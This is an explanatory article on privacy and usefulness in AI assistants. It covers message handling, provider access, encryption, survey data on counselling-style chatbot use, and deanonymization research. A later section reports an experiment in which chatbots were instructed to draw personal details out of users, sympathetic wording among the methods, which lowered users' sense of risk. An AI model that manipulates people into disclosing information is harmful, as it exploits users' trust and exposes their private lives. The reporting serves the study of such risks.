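# Privacy and usefulness in AI assistants: counselling conversations, and models run locally or on a company's servers

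## How a message to an assistant travels, and who can read it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Siri, is a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Many of them want a recipe or computer code, but others talk about an illness, a debt or a failing marriage, and tell the assistant things they might otherwise tell a doctor or a counsellor.

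Most assistants are server-hosted, meaning the model runs on a company's computers and receives the user's messages over the internet. This creates a trade-off between utility and exposure. Utility is how much an answer helps the user, which researchers measure in various ways, from human ratings to scores that another model assigns. Exposure is what anyone other than the user can read, keep or pass on from the conversation. Self-disclosure, or telling the assistant facts about oneself, tends to raise both. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension and interviewed 19 users, two of whom said of this trade-off, "You can't have it both ways". The researchers also noticed that users weigh a concrete benefit that arrives within seconds against a risk that is abstract and hard to reason about.

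### One message, from keyboard to deletion

Suppose someone types "I have been drinking since my divorce and my manager has noticed" into ChatGPT. Other providers' rules differ in detail, but a message to their assistants takes much the same route.

Before the message leaves the device, anyone who can open the phone or laptop can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide chosen conversations from the history and from search until the user enters a four-digit PIN. This helps against a relative who borrows the phone, but Tronco points out that it doesn't change what OpenAI holds or for how long. In ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces, locked chats still appear in the conversation logs that the organisation can obtain, so an employer may be able to read what someone writes about their manager from a company account.

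The app then encrypts the message for the journey with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The owner of the café's Wi-Fi and the internet provider can see that the device is connected to OpenAI and roughly how much data passes, but they cannot read the message.

TLS ends at the edge of the provider's network, often at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests across many servers. From there, the provider's systems hold readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's own alternative, lists the risks. A load balancer may record thousands of requests wholesale while engineers are troubleshooting. During an outage, administrators have very broad access and may copy user data by accident, and criminals try to steal their credentials to get the same access. Apple is promoting a product, so it has reason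 to dwell on these weaknesses, but its main complaint is hard to dispute. Outsiders generally have no way to check a provider's promise not to log something.

The server then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these through the model's layers together with the earlier turns of the conversation. The model produces the reply one token at a time, and the server sends it back encrypted with TLS. No one has to see any of this, though the people who administer the machines could.

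The exchange then goes into the chat history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays there until the user deletes it, whether or not they archive it. OpenAI and its service providers store the copies on their systems in the United States and elsewhere. Anyone who gets into the account can read the message.

Providers also run automated checks over conversations for signs of abuse or danger. OpenAI may send selected portions of content to outside contractors for safety purposes and for annotation, the labelling of examples by hand. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Users can opt out only of access for improving the models. The company says it logs all such access and limits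 it to those who need it. On the same help page, OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, though many people bring the service personal matters such as divorce.

OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, as its *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains. It does not train on conversations from business accounts unless they opt in. Most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 did not know they could opt out. A model may memorise a passage from its training data and reproduce it for a stranger.

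When the user finally deletes the chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company keeps a chat longer if security or the law requires it, as in 2025, when a federal court ordered it to retain even deleted and temporary conversations. It may also keep a chat that it had already "de-identified" and detached from the account. How well de-identification protects the user depends on how hard it is to identify the author from the conversation itself.

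### Why the provider can read it

Messaging services such as Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people talking hold the keys, and the company's servers pass along text they cannot decrypt. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why assistants do not work this way. End-to-end encryption spread first to data that no server needed to process, such as private messages and backups. When a server has to compute on the data, designers have usually had to either send it readable text or limit the service to what the user's device can do alone.

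An assistant is an extreme case because its whole service is processing the text. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that when two friends talk, the ends of the conversation are their phones, but when someone talks to a chatbot, the provider is one of the ends. Encryption in transit therefore still delivers a readable message to the provider. The provider also needs continuing access to chats for functions such as long-term memory. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company was seriously considering encryption, probably for temporary chats first, but had no timeline. The locked chats introduced fourteen months later did not add end-to-end encryption.

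Fully homomorphic encryption is the one real exception. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user's device turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and keeps the secret key. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and the decrypted result is very close to what the same arithmetic would have given on the unencrypted ones. A language model also needs operations that the scheme lacks, such as exponentials and division, so the engineers replace these with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. The server returns an encrypted result that only the user's device can decrypt. The server's operator can tell how long the prompt was but can't read it.

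Running a model on encrypted messages remains far too slow for conversation. With Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 processor to put a prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, through the model once. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different encrypted design, cut the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100, and to 21.6 seconds on eight processors of another type. These times cover only reading the prompt, and each token of the reply would take another pass through the model. In January 2025 Green thought the method usable only for very tiny models. Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, is already well above that size, but the models behind the leading assistants are a good deal larger.

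### The same fact told to a therapist and to an employer

Whether anyone has been wronged depends on more than who can read a message. Many researchers judge this using contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, privacy is kept when information flows in ways that the norms of its original setting allow. Researchers describe a flow by its setting, the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

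When a patient tells a therapist about their drinking, in confidence and for the sake of treatment, the disclosure fits the norms of therapy. If the therapist then tells the patient's employer, the information and the person it concerns are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. Almost anyone would call this a serious violation, even though the fact is no more shameful than before and only one more person knows it. An account that equates privacy with secrecy has trouble explaining why, since the patient had already given up the secret. The theory still allows the patient to tell a manager about the drinking in order to ask for leave, because that is a different flow, on the patient's own terms.

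The norms for assistants are unsettled. The user writes as they would to a counsellor, but the recipient is a software company that has to fix faults, wants to improve its models and must obey courts. The law generally protects such a chat less than a talk with a doctor or lawyer, and Altman has argued that conversations with an AI should have similar protection. The message about drinking also concerns the former spouse and the manager, neither of whom consented. Zhang and colleagues found many disclosures about third parties in the conversations they read.

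### Identifying someone without a name

Identifiers, such as a name, a street address or a phone number, point to a particular person. Sensitive content, such as a diagnosis or a drinking habit, is information that person would not want the wrong people to know. A doctor's email pasted into a chat may contain both, and software that strips out the names will leave the diagnosis in place. The example message contains no identifiers, but it is still not anonymous to the provider, which normally knows which account sent it.

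A message with no account attached may still identify its writer, because the details in it combine. If five independent details each fit one person in twenty, together they fit one person in 3.2 million, or about a hundred people in the United States. A sixth brings that down to about five. Real details overlap (few nineteen-year-olds are divorced), so the group shrinks more slowly than this, but it still shrinks. In the best-known demonstration, Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender alone single out 87% of the US population.

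Language models made it possible to do with ordinary prose what Sweeney had done with tidy records. In 2023, models given the posts of real Reddit users guessed traits such as location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research has concentrated too heavily on memorised training data, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with this kind of indirect inference.

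Newer models can use a person's traits to find their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names, handles and links from summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages. They then gave the summaries to AI agents that could search the web. The agents named 226 of the users correctly (67%), got 25 wrong, and made no guess for the rest. The researchers do not think the agents found anything that a skilled investigator would have missed, but the agents made the work cheaper, at between one and four dollars per profile.

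That test makes the agents look more capable than they are, since people who link their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. Another experiment by the same group used material closer to a chat with an assistant. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists about their work. By the researchers' own best judgement, the agents identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and named two people who did not fit. The rate for counselling conversations could well be lower, because a drinking problem is usually harder to search for than published research. But someone who talks to an assistant for months will probably mention their job, their town and their children's ages.

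Sensitive content can escape in the same indirect way. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a memory of a user's past activity and had them answer routine requests from third parties, such as a travel coordinator. A second model then read only the reply and guessed what it revealed. For a user with diabetes, an assistant might request a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes. When the researchers told the assistants to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named a sensitive trait outright. Even so, in 25.2% of cases, at least one of five sampled replies let the second model place the trait among its top three guesses. That figure is what remains after subtracting guesses that would have succeeded anyway. Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash did better, at about 16%.

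Careful wording is a weak defence against this, because people are bad at judging what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from snippets of text, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### Four arrangements and one curve

Engineers have four main ways of arranging a conversation with an assistant, and they differ in what reaches whom.

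- On an ordinary server, the provider decrypts the message, runs the model on it and keeps what its policies and the law require.
- On a server with confidential computing, the hardware isolates and encrypts data even during processing so that the machine's operator cannot read it, and the user's device can demand a signed proof of the server's software before sending anything.
- A local model runs wholly on the user's own phone or computer, so the message never leaves the device, but the model has to be small enough to fit.
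- Under delegation, a local model rewrites the request to leave out private details, sends the new version to a stronger server-hosted model and adapts the reply.

Confidential computing for language models is recent. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) names Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor to support it. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute on its own chips with a similar aim, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says it now also runs on Google Cloud. Green's post calls Apple's design a much weaker guarantee than encryption, because it depends on complicated hardware and software working as intended, but far better than an ordinary server.

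One can compare arrangements on a graph with exposure on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical. Each arrangement, at each of its settings, is a point. For any exposure *e*, *U\**(*e*) is the highest utility that any arrangement offers at exposure *e* or less. Plotting *U\**(*e*) against *e* gives the trade-off curve, which economists would call a Pareto frontier. The curve never slopes downwards, because someone who will tolerate more exposure can still choose any option available at a lower exposure.

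If one arrangement is more useful than a second and involves less exposure, nobody who cares only about those two things has a reason to choose the second. The same is true if the two are equal in one respect and the first is better in the other. If the first is more useful but involves more exposure, the choice depends on what the user has to lose.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, provide measured points for a graph of exposure against utility. They built a delegation system, removed one part at a time, and tested each version on 200 requests. They measured exposure as leakage, the share of private items still present in the rewritten request. They measured utility as how often a model judged the final answer to be at least as good as the answer to the unedited request.

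| Version of the system | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.6% | 65.5% |
| Without putting private details back into the reply | 52.6% | 62.0% |
| Without guidelines for rewriting | 60.7% | 71.5% |
| Without first listing the private details | 71.6% | 82.0% |

The complete system gives better answers than the version that does not restore the details, with identical leakage. The other two give better answers still, but leak more. From the complete system through those two, each additional percentage point of leakage comes with between 0.7 and 1 point more utility.

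That trade-off between privacy and usefulness is an average over very different details. Liu and colleagues found that deleting health information lowered an automatic quality score by 5.78 points for requests for personal support, but raised it slightly for requests to carry out a practical task. In the message about drinking, the user wants help with the drinking and the divorce, so an answer that ignored them would be useless. Including the manager's name would expose more information and barely improve the advice.

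The horizontal axis is the harder one to measure. Leakage counts the items that reach a server, regardless of who can read them there, so a full confession sent to a sealed machine that erases it after replying scores as badly as the same confession kept in a log that staff can open and a court can demand. The percentages are informative within one arrangement, but there is no agreed unit for comparing different arrangements. That comparison has to consider who could read the message, for how long, and whose assurances we are relying on.

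## Counselling by chatbot: what users gain and what they disclose

Someone who tells an assistant that they have been drinking since their divorce is using it much like a counsellor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March, and 16% said they had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Many of them were looking up symptoms or comparing treatments. Nine per cent of all adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion, which is the use closest to counselling.

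Other surveys give quite different figures, largely because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) covers emotional support from chatbots, and its figure is somewhat below the 28% of under-30s who told KFF they had used AI for their mental health. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a much higher figure from a poll of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Sampling error could explain only a few points of that difference, but "managing stress" is a loose phrase that might include asking for a calmer weekly schedule. AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support* reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the British government's AI Security Institute.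 One in three used AI for emotional support or social interaction, mostly through general-purpose chatbots, but only one in 25 did so daily. KFF asked the narrower question, so its 16% is the safer figure for American adults.

The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND Corporation study which found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or roughly 8.2 million people, had sought help from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them found the advice helpful, and nearly two-thirds had never told anyone about it, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026).

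### Why people turn to an assistant

Speed is the most common reason people give for asking AI about their health. In a KFF survey, 65% of those who had used AI for any physical or mental health question said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. A larger survey by West Health and Gallup, which covered more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, had a similar result. West Health puts the share who wanted answers quickly at 71%.

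Cost and waiting lists matter most to people with the fewest alternatives. About a fifth of the AI health users KFF surveyed said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they used AI, and about as many (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not.

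For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024 who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. About half described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One woman was putting herself through college with a part-time job and could not afford the counsellor she felt she needed. Another, a transgender woman in a very rural area, had few therapists nearby and bad memories of some she had seen. A third participant found it safer to describe traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it was not a person and would not judge her. She also valued having it there "whenever I need it". Several people thought their troubles were too ordinary for a therapist.

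In Verasight's survey of 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 74% said they could talk to another person if the chatbot disappeared, and 17% said they could not. People in that 17% could be left without help if they refused to disclose anything to a company.

Privacy draws people to assistants. More than a third of the people KFF surveyed who use AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. They want privacy from people they know, or from a doctor in person, and an assistant provides that. Strangers at a company may later read the conversation, but they are much easier to forget about.

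### What it does for them

Of those who had asked AI about their mental health, 85% told KFF they were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. The public is more doubtful. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. For depression, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them for support, 17% said they do more to help, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they were also the most pessimistic about using them for loneliness, with 49% saying chatbots do more harm than good.

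Neither user satisfaction nor public opinion shows whether anyone recovers. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would improve somewhat anyway, so a fair test needs a comparison group. The best-known such test is a 2025 trial of the chatbot Therabot, which Heinz, Mackin and colleagues reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Therabot is built on a language model that researchers at Dartmouth College trained further on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of Therabot (106 people) or a waiting list (104 people).

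After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among depressed people given Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. By eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. The researchers estimated the effect on depression at 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. The effect was about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. Participants used the app for more than six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

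These figures are hard to compare with ordinary care because the control group was on a waiting list. People told to wait get no attention and may put off looking for help elsewhere, so some of Therabot's advantage could come from its users getting any help at all. A trial against a human therapist, or even a good self-help book, would probably show a smaller difference.

The results carry over to ChatGPT or Claude only in part. They show that a language model can work as treatment for people with real symptoms. But Therabot was specially trained, its users were screened, and staff reviewed its messages and contacted participants when a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger. A general-purpose assistant has no such team, and its user decides what to use it for. Older evidence doesn't settle whether such assistants help, either. Kwesi and colleagues cite studies in which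 chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, but most chatbots built for mental health have followed scripts written by clinicians. They also cite evidence that general-purpose models tend to give incorrect or biased mental health advice.

Therabot's safeguard also reduced users' privacy, because it depended on people reading their conversations. Participants in a trial agree to this and know who the readers are.

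### What people type

Researchers need real conversations to study what people tell an assistant, but providers rarely release them. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing what they wrote. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking only one from each internet address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They used commercial software to find identifiers in the text and GPT-4 to sort the conversations by task and by sensitive topic.

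Over 70% of the conversations contained something the software classed as identifying, even though WildChat's curators had already tried to remove such details. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that this kind of software does not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

The 70% figure overstates how much people reveal about themselves, because the software flags names of people and organisations regardless of whose they are. It found a person's name in 89% of requests for stories and scripts, and most of those names presumably belonged to characters. Such software also makes mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues checked 200 ChatGPT conversations that a different tool had flagged, only 106 contained identifying information. The 15% figure is closer to what matters in counselling, because it would include the message about drinking and divorce, while the 70% would not.

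A person's name appeared in 63% of conversations in which people sought personal advice. Names in these conversations are much more likely than names in others to belong to a real partner, friend or boss.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to ChatGPT or Claude today. WildChat's users knew they were sharing their conversations, which may have made some of them more careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that free access without an account may also have attracted people with requests they would not have made elsewhere. The conversations were also with early models, from before assistants had much memory of past chats.

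Totals also don't show the order in which users disclose things. In one conversation that Zhang and colleagues read, the user had set ChatGPT up as a therapist. The user described some experiences and asked for advice, then responded to the advice with more and more specific details. One man they interviewed said he had told ChatGPT that he missed his brother, who had died. The chatbot asked him to talk about his brother ("He wanted to know everything," the man said of it), and he shared a great many memories.

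### What people say they would share

People sound more guarded when researchers ask them directly. For *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least monthly. They asked how willing people would be to share each of 12 kinds of information, assuming it was relevant to the task.

| Kind of information | Not at all willing to share |
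|---|---|
| Personality and interests | 5.7% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% |
| Health and medical history | 20.9% |
| Personal life and relationships | 32.7% |
| Work documents and other work content | 47.9% |
| Identifying contact details | 65.9% |
| Banking details | 93.4% |

Participants were guarded about information a thief could use, but four in five were willing, at least to some degree, to share their medical history, and two-thirds were willing to share details of their relationships. These are the two subjects a counsellor most needs to hear about. On average, participants had taken only 1.4 of the eight privacy precautions on the researchers' list, and only 27% had ever removed sensitive details from a prompt.

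*From Awareness to Practice*, an American survey of 267 users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, found a similar ranking of what people are reluctant to share. Users were generally uncomfortable sharing personal data. They guarded credit card, social security and phone numbers most closely and were more willing to share preferences and details of relationships. Their comfort depended mainly on their experience with chatbots and hardly at all on age, gender or education. The researchers recruited through social media, friends and colleagues, so their sample may not represent American users in general.

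*AI is from the devil*, by Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, surveyed 422 people from several countries: 138 used only online services such as ChatGPT, 41 used only a local model, 122 used both, and 121 used neither. Three-quarters of the non-users would be at least moderately worried about a service having data on their physical health, against less than half of the users. Worry does not seem to be the main reason non-users stay away, though. When they explained their reasons in their own words, 65% said they had no need or opportunity, and only 10% mentioned a lack of trust. Users may worry less because familiarity has reassured them, or people who worry less may be quicker to try new things, and a single survey cannot show which.

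Half of the people in the survey who used both online services and a local model gave privacy as a reason for running the local model, yet this group told online services more than people who used only those services did. Only 19.7% had never shared anything about their mental health with an online service, compared with 54.3% of those who used online services alone. They were also more likely to use online services for emotional support (40% against 12%). The most likely explanation is that they are enthusiasts who use every kind of AI for more purposes. Some may also have misunderstood the question about running a local model, since 36% of online-service users in the screening survey said they ran one, which is surprisingly high for something that takes technical effort to set up.

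Zufferey and colleagues point out that people who never share something may never have had a reason to. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write code, for example, has no reason to mention depression. The 54.3% figure therefore does not mean that more than half of users would refuse.

### Why people tell so much

The gap between people's stated caution and what they disclose comes partly from how researchers measure each. In surveys, they ask about "health and medical history" as a category, but when they study conversations, they count every name and every mention of drugs. The British figures also show that people were never very reluctant to discuss the subjects that come up in counselling. These reasons don't fully explain the gap. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, but 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal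 medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, and 65% of these uploaders were concerned about privacy.

Urgent need largely explains why some users take no precautions. Of the 11 people in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews who took none, seven acknowledged that harm was possible but felt that immediate relief outweighed it. One described her thinking at the time as "What can I do right now?" The researchers call this an emergency privacy trade-off, in which an urgent psychological need takes priority over a distant and uncertain harm. Distress also leaves people with less energy for reading policies and changing settings. Another participant remarked that someone in crisis will not stop to switch on a VPN. A VPN hides a user's internet address from the chatbot's provider, but not the messages.

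The style of a chatbot's replies also affects what people disclose. Six of the 19 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed treated ChatGPT as something like a pen pal or a therapist, and two said they loved sharing details of their lives because of its positive feedback. Kwesi and colleagues found that some participants assumed a chatbot that talked like a therapist had a therapist's obligations. Seven of their 21 participants believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA covered what they told a chatbot. HIPAA, the US law that limits what healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors may do with patient records, does not cover most chatbot companies. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed she had agreed to something similar when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. In terms of contextual integrity, she expected a software company to follow the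 norms of the consulting room because the conversation felt the same.

When users disclose information gradually, it is hard for them to notice how much they have shared in total. If someone mentions their drinking, a counsellor would ask how much they drink, since when, and whether anyone at home knows, and an assistant may well ask the same. Each answer adds only a little and clearly helps with the next piece of advice. After twenty answers, the user may have disclosed their children's ages, an incident at work and a night they have told nobody else about. Few people would type all of that in their first message, and survey questions about "willingness to share health information" don't measure decisions made this gradually.

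Finally, people seem to underestimate the risk of emotional disclosures. Kwesi and colleagues coined the term "intangible vulnerability" to describe how participants recognised that these disclosures were deeply personal, yet thought they needed less protection than a card number or an address. One man was reassured that he had given ChatGPT no financial information. Another, who had discussed his weight with it because he did not want to burden his wife, thought a hacker would be disappointed by his data. People can easily picture a fraudulent purchase made with a stolen card number, but they may not think of how an employer, an insurer or a former spouse in a custody dispute could use a confession about drinking.

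Users who fear the wrong people also take the wrong precautions. Participants who worried about hackers tended to leave out names and other identifiers, while the larger group who worried about employers or insurers rarely changed what they typed. About half of the 21 participants took some precaution. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book, and another kept her dates vague. These disguises may hide a user's identity from a casual reader, but not from a provider that knows whose account it is. Kwesi and colleagues suspect that the sense of control from such precautions may even encourage people to say more.

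Some basic mistakes about how assistants work lie behind this. Zhang and colleagues asked their participants to draw what happens to a message. Four drew text going in and an answer coming out, almost as if by magic. Eight imagined a search engine that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Only six, all with technical backgrounds, described a trained model producing a reply word by word. Eight participants also believed that the company used their messages only to judge whether an answer had been good, so they could not see how a detail they typed might turn up in a reply to someone else. Many users are similarly mistaken about what deletion and opt-outs achieve. In the British survey, 91% thought a company's staff might read users' chats, but only 39.8% had heard of it happening.

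### Chatbots designed to draw people out

The evidence so far comes from assistants not designed to collect personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of designing chatbots to collect it. They wrote four sets of background instructions and combined each with three open-weight models to make 12 chatbots. The ordinary chatbots had no instruction to collect personal information. The direct ones asked for it openly, and the benefit-first ones were told to answer the user's request before asking. The empathetic ones also responded with sympathy, reassurance and acceptance.

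The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one chatbot each, between 40 and 45 per chatbot, and let them talk about whatever they liked. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of the conversation. They learned its real purpose afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation across 103 categories, and its counts agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 60 conversations.

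| Chatbot | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 people caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Close to none for most people | Low | 7.5% |
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-first | High | 40% |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | High | 42.5% |
| Empathetic | More than ordinary, fewer than the other two | Lower than direct and benefit-first | 10% |

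All three data-seeking chatbots obtained much more personal information than the ordinary one. Over 90% of people who talked to a data-seeking chatbot gave personal details, compared with 24% of a separate group whom the researchers asked to fill in a form in return for a more personalised chat.

The empathetic chatbot asked for personal details about as often as the direct and benefit-first ones but received fewer, although a quick reading of the paper's abstract could suggest that it drew out the most. Participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and found its questions about as relevant and justified. People resisted the blunter chatbots. They expressed discomfort in a third of the conversations with the direct one, and one participant said it felt like an interrogation. Some gave an obviously invented name. Hardly anyone objected to the empathetic chatbot, though a few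 found its expressions of empathy inauthentic, and people were about as unlikely to lie to it as to the ordinary one. A company that wanted accurate information and no complaints might well prefer it.

Most of the details were not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health conditions and income came up less. The participants were paid to take part in a single conversation and were not dealing with a crisis. The ordinary chatbot also rarely asked for anything personal, so much of the difference between it and the others comes from people answering the questions they were asked. An assistant in a counselling conversation has good reasons to ask questions, and users want it to.

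People also disclosed more to the largest of the three models, Llama 3 70B, than to the two smaller ones. They noticed that it asked for too much but did not consider it riskier or trust it less. All three models are weak by current standards, so a newer one might be even better at keeping people talking.

### A fair bargain, or a steered one?

One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees, an older man who used ChatGPT every day and asked it for medical advice, thought he had to give something up for its benefits and called the exchange "a fair game". His view is defensible. Users find the assistants helpful, and some have no other help available. They are also selective about what they disclose. The British users would tell an assistant about their health but almost never their bank details, which is sensible enough, since only the health information is needed for the help they want.

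People can resist when they think they are being asked for too much. In the experiment, they lied to the pushy chatbots and complained about them. Fifteen of Zhang and colleagues' 19 interviewees had at some point disguised or left out details. Withholding details can make the answers less useful. One interviewee asked for financial advice without mentioning his income or his children, got a generic answer and gave up. Some people are glad to contribute, and five of the 21 in the mental health interviews hoped that their conversations would improve AI for others with the same troubles.

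But the exchange is fair only if users know what they are giving up, and most of the evidence suggests that they do not. Of the 21 people in those mental health interviews, a third wrongly thought a health privacy law protected them, 17 had only a vague idea of how the company might store or use what they said, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Five took no precautions because they were sure that precautions were pointless, which is resignation rather than agreement. The experiment also found that a warm manner can lower people's sense of risk while the chatbot goes on collecting their information. Ordinary assistants have a warm manner too, and it does not limit what a company may do with a conversation.

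The experiment shows how easily someone could deliberately use an assistant's sympathy and follow-up questions to draw out personal information, with instructions that take little technical skill to write. It does not show that the makers of assistants set out to do this. Sympathy and follow-up questions are a large part of what makes any counsellor useful, and an assistant without them would probably help less. But they can also stop people thinking about who else is listening, and so steer them into disclosing more without anyone intending it.

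Zhang and colleagues' interviews included a small test of whether better information would change what people disclose. Sixteen participants had not raised the possibility that a model might memorise what they typed and repeat it to a stranger, so the interviewers explained it to them. Most remained unconcerned, often because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive or found the danger too abstract. Four were surprised and more worried, and three of those said they might change what they shared.

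Most people would have accepted much the same trade-off had they understood that risk, but this may be a poor guide to how they would respond to other risks. In the British survey, 74% were slightly or not at all concerned about a company training its models on users' chats, but 52% were highly concerned by a scenario in which it sold insights from conversations about illness to advertisers. A better test would be to tell people who use an assistant as a counsellor exactly who can read the conversation, and then see what they type.

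## An experiment on how much personal detail improves an answer

Even a user who knew exactly who could read a conversation would have to decide what to leave out, and would need some idea of how much each detail contributes to the answer. Liu and colleagues tried to measure this before they built their delegation system. They deleted one personal detail at a time from a prompt and scored how much the answer changed.

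### How the experiment works

The researchers began with 9,757 prompts, about 60% of which came from real conversations with chatbots. For each of the rest, a model added details from an invented person's profile to a question that contained nothing sensitive. From the full set, the researchers chose 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each, so that the same number could be removed from every prompt.

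Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the prompts into six purposes and the statements into seven kinds. The purpose closest to counselling, "personalised interaction and support", also includes casual chat and role-play. "Health and wellness" covers mental health, medical conditions, medication and fitness habits.

For each statement, Gemini rewrote the prompt without it and kept the other four. Gemini then answered both the original prompt and the edited one, and a reward model scored the two answers. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, which developers mostly use to train assistants. The effect of deleting the statement is the difference between the scores:

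ΔR = R(sanitised) − R(original)

A negative ΔR means the answer got worse. The points have no natural unit, but the formula developers commonly use to train reward models roughly converts them into probabilities. If one answer scores *d* points higher than another to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A lead of one point means 73%, and three points means 95%. This applies only to a single pair of answers, because an average of −5 could come from a few prompts where the answer got much worse and many where nothing changed, rather than a similar drop on every prompt.

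### What deleting a detail costs

| Kind of detail deleted | Purpose of the prompt | Average ΔR |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Personal interaction and support | −5.78 |
| Health | Analysis and reasoning | +0.12 |
| Health | Task execution | +0.19 |
| Social (family, friends, colleagues) | Personal interaction and support | −2.07 |
| Social | Task execution | −14.25 |
| Financial | Looking up information | +0.56 |

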